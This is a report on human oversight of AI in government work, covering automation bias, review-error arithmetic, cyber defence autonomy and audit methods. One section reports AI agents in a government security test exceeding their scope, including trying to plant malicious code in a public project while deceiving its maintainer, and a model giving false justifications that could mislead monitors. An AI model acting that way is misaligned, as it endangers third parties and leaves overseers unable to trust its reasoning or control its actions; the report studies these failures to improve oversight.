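The conclusion that "oversight degrades the overseer" applies Bainbridge's argument about industrial operators to AI agents. Overseeing agents is harder still because the overseer is often also the user. A caseworker, for example, wants the agent to finish a task but also has to keep looking for reasons to stop it.

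Mitchell and colleagues also describe a potential feedback loop. Developers often train models on signs of human approval. If tired overseers approve confident plans that are easy to skim, training may produce more plans of that kind, which overseers will find even harder to question. Mitchell and colleagues do not report an experiment that demonstrates this loop.

The third premise is the most important and has the least direct support. The evidence includes research on skill loss and overreliance, programmers' accounts of how tedious reviewing an agent's work is, and an early study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. In the Wharton puzzle experiments, people also relied heavily on a faulty assistant, but the session was short. A more direct test would follow the same overseers for months and measure whether they became worse at catching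 an agent's errors.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people a page to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise an action within a plan already under way. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. This makes adaptation harder but does not rule it out, and Anthropic's figures on interruptions suggest that some users do change how they supervise agents.

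Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs would help, but not that they would solve the problem, because people need attention and judgment to use them and an explanation can be wrong. They also reject the idea that training agents to follow human intentions will make oversight unnecessary, since nobody has shown that agents can be made that reliable. They criticise how organisations use agents now, and believe better design and working practices could make oversight effective.

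### Does checking an analysis mean redoing it?

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026), a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, makes a different argument about policing. It starts with tools built for a single task, such as facial recognition. An officer who receives a possible match decides whether it makes sense by checking it against other information, such as whether the person was in prison on the day of the crime. The officer does not have to repeat the software's calculation.

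A general-purpose model can write the whole analysis that a police officer would otherwise have written. Relins and Birks argue that to find an error in it, the officer must either already know the correct analysis or work it out independently. The officer therefore either did not need the model or has to repeat its work, so a police force cannot fully have both meaningful oversight and time savings.

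This is convincing for open-ended summaries. Suppose a model condenses 3,000 messages between a couple into one page and concludes that there is no sign of coercion. Every sentence could be accurate and the page could still omit three threats, which the officer would discover only by reading the messages. Asking the model to justify its conclusion might not help, because Relins and Birks cite research in which the reasons models gave often did not reflect what had determined their answers.

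Some answers, however, are much easier to check than to produce. Most people need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to give 8,051, but anyone with a calculator can confirm in seconds that 83 × 97 is correct. If the model says that three messages contain threats and gives their locations, the officer can read all three in a minute. Checking that a shift roster gives everyone two rest days is also quicker than writing one. But these checks cannot show whether the model missed a fourth threat or whether a better roster exists.

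Automatic tests let programmers check software with little effort, but they cover only the requirements that someone thought to write down. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study by Rein in which code that passed its tests was often still unfit for use.

Relins and Birks also go too far in treating a model as redundant whenever the reviewer knows the answer. An officer who attended an incident can probably check a draft report faster than they could write one. The UK social worker who caught Copilot's false summary still had to read it, but she may not have had to repeat the assessment.

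Police forces can also estimate a model's error rate without redoing all its work. If analysts redo 100 summaries chosen at random from 2,000 and find four with serious errors, the true error rate is probably between about 1 and 10 percent. This check takes 5 percent of the work of redoing them all, but it would find only four of about 80 bad summaries if the true rate were 4 percent. The estimate may also become out of date. Relins and Birks note that findings about one task or version of a model may not apply to the next.

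Their claim is strongest when an omission or a matter of judgment could change the outcome for a particular person, as in much police work and casework. It is also hard to predict which outputs will have such effects, because a summary written for administrative convenience may later be what a supervisor reads when deciding whether to protect a child. Relins and Birks want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose models until there is enough evidence about how the models behave in specific policing tasks.

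### Unsanctioned actions in UK government tests

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that agents in its own tests had targeted real people and organisations on the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, researchers ran a cyber security exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions beyond the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

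In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and to deceive the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although it wrote that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

The agents began these actions on 25 July, but AISI did not detect them until 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch this test as it ran. Staff could have stopped the agents at any time, but did not know they needed to until the alert. They then ended all the runs within about an hour.

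AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so these were not the versions available to the public. It had also misconfigured some runs, which made the task appear impossible without going beyond its scope, but agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents used material it had left behind. The 10 runs were therefore not independent, and an agency should not expect the same rate in ordinary use.

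AISI is tightening control of internet access, which staff will have to justify. It is also introducing live monitoring that can flag or block actions outside a test's scope. It will check that tasks can be solved as intended and design tests on the assumption that a capable agent may exceed its limits. It is auditing earlier tests for similar behaviour and plans an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

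In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported on simulated versions of the test. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 frequently treated its targets as simulated, for reasons that did not hold up. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in other companies' models. They warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder, because an overseer who reads that a target is simulated might believe it.

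### How governments plan to use agents

The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* promises that the Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. But the network's agents search the intelligence and draft the options, so they influence which developments a commander hears about before there is anything to approve. The announcement does not explain how a commander would check options that appear within seconds.

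The programme's planned scope is broad. MeriTalk reports that its first uses are in military decision-making and "predictive targeting". The Pentagon's digital and AI office (CDAO) planned to deploy initial targeting agents within a year. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes experiments with agents "from campaign planning through execution".

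Army Cyber Command expects to reduce human checks on its AI agents. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), a DefenseScoop report, describes how a task force set up in April trained agents on an isolated test network and later let them work on the Army's part of the Pentagon network. The task force has now planned a cyber protection team made up entirely of agents. Lieutenant General Eubank said the command would "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time".

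This gradual approach lets the command collect evidence before giving an agent more freedom, although success on routine tasks may be weak evidence of how the agent will behave in an unusual attack. Eubank also said that none of the agents "have strayed to this point", but this is the command's own claim and is only as reliable as its monitoring. AISI could honestly have made the same claim on 27 July because it did not yet know that its agents had begun exceeding their limits two days earlier.

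Civilian guidance recommends similar limits. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It advises organisations to restrict an agent's powers and access in advance, require human approval at significant checkpoints, test and monitor the agent, and prepare users to take responsibility. A benefits department following it would probably require approval before stopping a payment. The approving official could still miss the wrongly addressed letter unless they also saw that there were two addresses.

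The UK government's *AI Playbook* (2025) tells departments to keep meaningful human control at the right stages. Those stages are harder to identify when an agent chooses its own steps. In the United States, the oversight requirements in M-25-21 would also apply to an agent that a federal agency used as a principal basis for stopping someone's benefits.

### Cyber defence at machine speed

The strongest pressure to remove human approval comes from cyber defence. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that defenders can move only at human speed if a person must decide on every response, while an attacker may let software decide. It cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between a software flaw's disclosure and the first observed attack that uses it. The tracker shows this average falling to a month in 2025 and a day in 2026, and projects that it will reach one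 minute by 2028.

The piece argues that people should keep making most defence decisions. It presents cyber as the easier place to start with autonomy, because mistakes there put fewer lives directly at risk than mistakes with weapons. It also raises the same dilemma as Relins and Birks. Repeating the software's work removes much of the speed advantage, but a reviewer who doesn't repeat it may add little protection.

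The Army's Project Griffin aims to develop agents that detect malicious activity and respond to it autonomously. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, told an October conference that "we can't shy away from fully embracing the technology because of potential fears", MeriTalk reports. He argued that attackers would use AI whatever rules the United States adopted.

The case against removing human approval is that a defensive agent needs the power to change or disconnect the systems it protects. If it mistakes normal traffic for an attack and cuts off a supply depot, it causes the kind of disruption it was meant to prevent. An attacker could try to provoke that mistake. The AISI incident also points to the risk that an agent pursues its goal outside the limits its operators intended, and a defensive agent could have much wider access to government systems than the agents in that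 test.

Human approval may not be the main cause of delay either. *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (2026) reports that Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, the Pentagon's cyber defence commander, blames the networks' condition on that backlog. Suppose a fix takes 20 minutes to approve. If installing it on old equipment takes three weeks, the approval accounts for less than 0.1 percent of the total time. If software can install it in one minute, the approval accounts for about 95 percent.

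A command could let agents take limited, reversible actions immediately and require approval for the rest. An agent might disconnect one suspicious laptop for an hour but need permission to disconnect a whole base. The command would still have to know what each machine was for, because an hour offline might be harmless for an office laptop but dangerous for one an air-defence crew was using.

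## How can oversight be designed so that it works?

Even if an agency lets its software take small, reversible steps alone, people still have to review the larger ones. In their framework *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and they warn that overseers can introduce errors and biases of their own. By that standard, a review step works only if it prevents more harm than it causes.

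### When review adds errors

Suppose software makes 1,000 benefit recommendations a day and 50 of them are wrong. Reviewers catch 40 percent of the wrong ones, which leaves 30. They also overturn 3 percent of the 950 correct ones, which adds 28.5. On an average day the office now makes about 58 wrong decisions, more than if nobody had reviewed anything. If the reviewers caught 70 percent and wrongly overturned only 1 percent, about 25 errors would remain, half the original number. The general formula is:

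errors after review = wrong recommendations × (1 − catch rate) + correct recommendations × wrongful override rate

This office has 19 correct recommendations for every wrong one, so review reduces errors only if the catch rate is more than 19 times the wrongful override rate. The catch rate is about 13 times the wrongful override rate for the weaker team, whose review therefore adds errors, and 70 times for the stronger team, whose review reduces them. This calculation counts every error equally. If missing a wrong recommendation did twice as much harm as overturning a correct one, even the weaker team's review would do more good than harm.

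Telling the weaker team to be more suspicious would probably increase its total errors. Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones (sensitivity) from the amount of evidence the reviewer wants before acting (the criterion). *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that researchers should look at both, because measures of overall performance can hide different patterns of error. Under the theory's standard model, the weaker team could catch 70 percent of the errors by demanding less evidence before overturning a recommendation. But it would also overturn about 13.5 percent of the correct recommendations, raising the daily total to about 143 errors. To match the stronger team, the reviewers would have to get better at telling good recommendations from bad, which takes evidence, time or skill.

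### At the screen

Designers can make people think before they accept a machine's advice. Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing" for a step that interrupts quick judgment at the moment of decision, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with 199 online participants. Each participant identified the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in photographs of meals and chose a replacement. A simulated AI offered suggestions, but it failed to recognise the highest-carbohydrate ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

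In one version, participants had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they asked. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and some worked without AI. The table shows the share who picked the right ingredient to remove.

| Questions | No AI | AI with an immediate explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
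|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Those the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled people's success when the AI was wrong, although they still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI. Their overall results did not improve significantly. Judging by the averages, they lost most of the gain by doing slightly worse when the AI was right. Forcing may therefore have made them warier of all advice without making them much better at recognising bad advice. It could still be worthwhile where accepting a wrong recommendation does far more harm than rejecting a correct one.

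The three versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer asking for a first judgement over imposing a pause. Participants found the forcing designs more complex. On the full task, which included choosing the replacement, forcing significantly helped only participants who enjoy mental effort.

In a benefits office, an official would read the file and record a provisional decision before seeing the software's score. This takes longer than checking a score, but it leaves a record of what the official would have decided without the software. An auditor could then see how often the score changed a decision.

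Explanations are a more common remedy, but the evidence for them is mixed. In the meal experiment, the explanation screen listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. People could have noticed the missing ingredient by comparing the list with the photograph, but few found the right answer. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people seldom evaluate each explanation and instead form a general opinion of the AI's competence, which the mere presence of an explanation can improve. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* cites studies in which explanations led people to trust incorrect recommendations, and one in which explanations increased trust even though they were unrelated to how the algorithm worked.

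But in several of the experiments with uncrewed vehicles, fuller displays of the agent's reasoning improved people's choices. Some of the participants had outside information, such as the commander's intent, that they could compare with the reasoning. If that is why the displays helped, an explanation should be most useful when it directs an official to something they can check. For example, "The employer reported £900 in March and the claimant reported £400" would be more useful than "Income pattern: high risk" because it gives the official two records to open.

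Showing the machine's uncertainty has had similarly uneven results. Some participants in the meal experiment also saw the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever the AI was unsure, but they did not do significantly better than those who saw only the explanation. Sterz and colleagues describe the benefits of confidence scores as inconsistent.

These results come largely from people with little at stake. The meal study paid participants $2.50 for about 15 minutes' work, with a small bonus for the best performer in each batch. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine of the studies it reviewed and none in four others. The evidence was much weaker where experts worked on tasks from their own jobs. Professionals may therefore need less forcing than online participants, but an agency would have to test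 that with its own staff.

### In the job

Even a good screen helps little if reviewers have no time to read it. If the office with 1,000 recommendations has 48 reviewer-hours a day, each case gets under three minutes. Reviewing only the 200 riskiest cases would allow over 14 minutes for each.

Whether this helps depends on how well the office can identify risky cases. Suppose the 200 include 35 of the 50 errors, and the extra time lets reviewers catch 80 percent of those while wrongly overturning 1 percent of the correct recommendations. About 24 errors would remain, including 15 in cases nobody reviewed. If the selection were no better than chance, the 200 cases would include only ten errors and about 44 would remain. The software's confidence scores may be a poor guide, because errors with the highest scores would not be selected for review.

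*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* examined oversight as a job. Twelve people with experience of marking, all from computer science or psychology, had 20 minutes to check 82 student answers that an AI had graded, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Most started by re-marking every answer, then realised they could not finish. Participants described feeling frustrated, bored or useless. One, who had focused on answers with full marks, felt guilty about lowering grades that students would otherwise have kept.

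When they discussed how they would do the job in future, all four groups preferred to check a selection of answers, such as unusual ones or those with zero or full marks. One group also wanted to look for students whom the AI had wrongly failed. The groups then designed screens for the job, and two of them left out the buttons for accepting or rejecting each answer, providing only a button to finish the task. One of these two also separated finding errors from correcting them, so that overseers would not slip back into marking. The designs were on paper, and nobody tested whether they helped people catch more errors.

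A UK benefits office that copied this approach would have to provide the safeguards for automated decisions. Under the ICO's draft guidance, the 800 unreviewed decisions would have no meaningful human involvement, so claimants facing significant decisions would be entitled to those safeguards. The office could instead hire enough reviewers to consider every case.

The study also suggests combining dull oversight with other tasks. For a caseworker, this could mean deciding some claims without the software, which would maintain the skills needed for reviewing.

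Green cites research in which automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. General warnings are easy to forget, so an office might do better to teach reviewers about specific, known failures. For example, they could practise on claims from seasonal workers whose earnings the software had wrongly spread across the year. They would then know which claims to look at closely and what a mistake looks like.

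Reviewers also need to be able to disagree without being punished. Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override, a practice that Green thinks researchers should evaluate. He also cites evidence that people's overrides often make decisions worse, which supports requiring these checks. But the checks can also discourage justified overrides, as in the case of the penalised caseworker. To even out the burden, an office could also require reasons for a random sample of the recommendations that reviewers accept. It could also promise that nobody's performance rating will suffer for an override that was reasonable on the evidence available. Such protections are supported by what is known about incentives, but there do not appear to be any field trials of them.

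### A field trial in child protection

Field evidence on any of these measures is scarce. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on oversight is conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial tasks. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, report one of the few randomised trials with professionals making real decisions. The trial ran in a Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children.

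Teams of about five social workers met on weekday mornings to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For families selected at random, a team could consult a score from 1 to 20, reflecting the predicted chance that the child would go into foster care within two years. For the other families, the software hid the score. The teams were free to ignore the score, but they consulted it in at least 73 percent of the decisions where it was available.

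Children in the group with scores had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated about the same share of children in both groups. An index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046, just inside the usual threshold for statistical significance). The benefits were concentrated in complex cases, such as those where the team expressed uncertainty in its notes.

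The teams investigated high-scoring children no more often than before, so they did not get these results by following the score. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams from having to piece together a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. When teams had a score, their meeting notes mentioned family structure and changes over time more often.

Several features of these meetings may have protected the teams from relying too heavily on the software. The teams heard the full allegation before anyone looked up the score, so they always had important information that the model did not use. Their training included examples in which following the score would be wrong, such as a child with no recorded history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse. They also had to reach a unanimous decision. The tool helped even though nobody explained to them why a particular score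 was high or low.

The trial cannot establish which of these features mattered, because it varied only access to the score. It also had no group in which the software decided alone, partly because the law ruled that out. Grimon and Mills instead estimated how the software would have performed alone, using assumptions that favoured it. Under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, the teams with scores still did slightly better than the software at preventing harm, but the difference was not statistically significant.

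### In the institution

The Colorado researchers measured outcomes after the county had begun using the tool, but Green wants agencies to produce evidence before launch. Under his proposal, called institutional oversight, an agency would first write a report justifying the use of the algorithm. Some uses would be forbidden no matter how accurate the software was. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

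If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, software could make most of the decisions. If it needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide without it. In mixed cases, people would decide alone unless research showed that the algorithm improved their decisions.

If the plan relied on human oversight, the agency would have to show that people could provide it. Researchers would start with quick experiments on members of the public and then test the staff who would use the system. The agency would also have to plan how to monitor the oversight after launch. The public or an elected body would then review the report and decide whether to approve the system. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get council approval before using surveillance technology.

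This would put the burden of proof on the agency's leaders, who choose the system, instead of on the staff who operate it. The main objection is cost. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares such tests with simple checklists. An auditor can quickly confirm that a system has a stop button and that its overseers have attended a course, but the office that makes 58 errors a day could pass that inspection. Testing whether overseers catch errors requires people who know how to run experiments. An agency may have to repeat the test when its software or staff changes, and the results may not apply to another office. As a compromise, the paper suggests that auditors start with a checklist and run tests where its results are unclear.

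After launch, someone other than the reviewer has to look for patterns across decisions. Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight of individual outputs from systemic oversight, in which specialists study many decisions and can retrain the software or redesign the work. They add a compliance layer to enforce legal and contractual duties. A systemic audit could look for discrimination that is hard to see in any single file. The auditors need access to the original records and independence from the managers whose targets depend on the system.

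Auditors will find it easier to measure errors than to prove what caused them. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, conclude that expert testimony is, for now, the only viable way to prove that automation bias has occurred or that an oversight scheme is prone to it. But an audit can still count how many wrong recommendations reviewers approved, for example 30 out of 50, without establishing why they approved them.

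Appeals give claimants a remedy and inform the agency, but they miss many errors. Suppose 25 errors remain each day, 15 of them harm claimants, and one in five of those claimants appeals. The office would receive three justified appeals a day and would hear nothing from people who had wrongly received too much. For an appeal to be a real check, the person hearing it should examine the records afresh, not just confirm that the first reviewer followed the procedure.

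Someone must have the authority to suspend a system if audits or appeals reveal a serious fault. Green argues that if an agency would trust a system only if humans overrode it often, the agency should improve the system or stop using it. He describes how Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, and the detective and commanding officer faced discipline. Better detective work might have prevented the arrest, but keeping the system in use was the chief's decision, and by Green's account the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

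An office also needs a way to decide claims while the system is suspended. If each claim takes 20 minutes without software, 1,000 claims a day need about 333 hours of work, about seven times the 48 hours a day the review team can provide. An office that has cut its caseworkers may therefore keep a faulty system running because it cannot handle the claims without it. It could plan for a suspension by deciding in advance what error rate would trigger one, which payments would continue unchanged, and which claims staff would handle first.

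### How to measure oversight

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to plant errors. The office adds cases with known wrong recommendations to the normal queue, records whether reviewers catch them, and removes them before they affect anyone. Langer and colleagues describe a similar test, in which overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers assess whether they detect and correct bad outputs. The office also has to include recommendations it knows are correct, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

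A small test gives only a rough estimate of how many errors reviewers catch. If they catch 14 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably between 48 and 85 percent. If they catch 70 of 100, the range narrows to about 60 to 78 percent. The planted errors must also resemble real ones. Reviewers who spot a birth date in the future may still miss a plausible but incorrect income figure. If planted errors are too frequent, reviewers may become more alert than usual, and the test will overstate their performance.

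Override rates are easier to collect but are a poor measure of quality. In the invented office, the weaker team overturns an average of 48.5 recommendations a day, 20 of them wrong and 28.5 correct. The stronger team overturns 44.5, 35 of them wrong and 9.5 correct. Their override rates are almost the same, at 4.9 and 4.5 percent, but the weaker team leaves more than twice as many errors. Green notes that some official guidance treats very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that people are not really deciding. By that standard, the weaker team would look slightly better.

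Override rates can still help an agency decide which cases to check. If one reviewer never overrides the system, or a team's rate halves after a software update, a manager has reason to examine the files. Green also recommends tracking overrides for racial disparities, since reviewers may use their discretion more generously for some groups than for others.

To estimate how many errors remain, auditors need to redo a random sample of finished decisions, including approvals that nobody questioned. If 1 percent of decisions are wrong, a sample of 299 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one error, because the chance that all 299 are correct is 0.99^299, or just under 5 percent. If an audit of 299 cases finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1 percent. An office that makes 1,000 decisions a day could still be making nearly ten mistakes a day.

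Auditors need much larger samples to find rarer errors. If a mistake occurs once in 1,000 decisions, they would have to redo 2,995 cases to have the same chance of finding one. These figures apply only if auditors recognise every error they see. If they recognise only 70 percent, they need 427 cases instead of 299 when 1 percent of decisions are wrong, so an office should test its auditors with planted errors as well.
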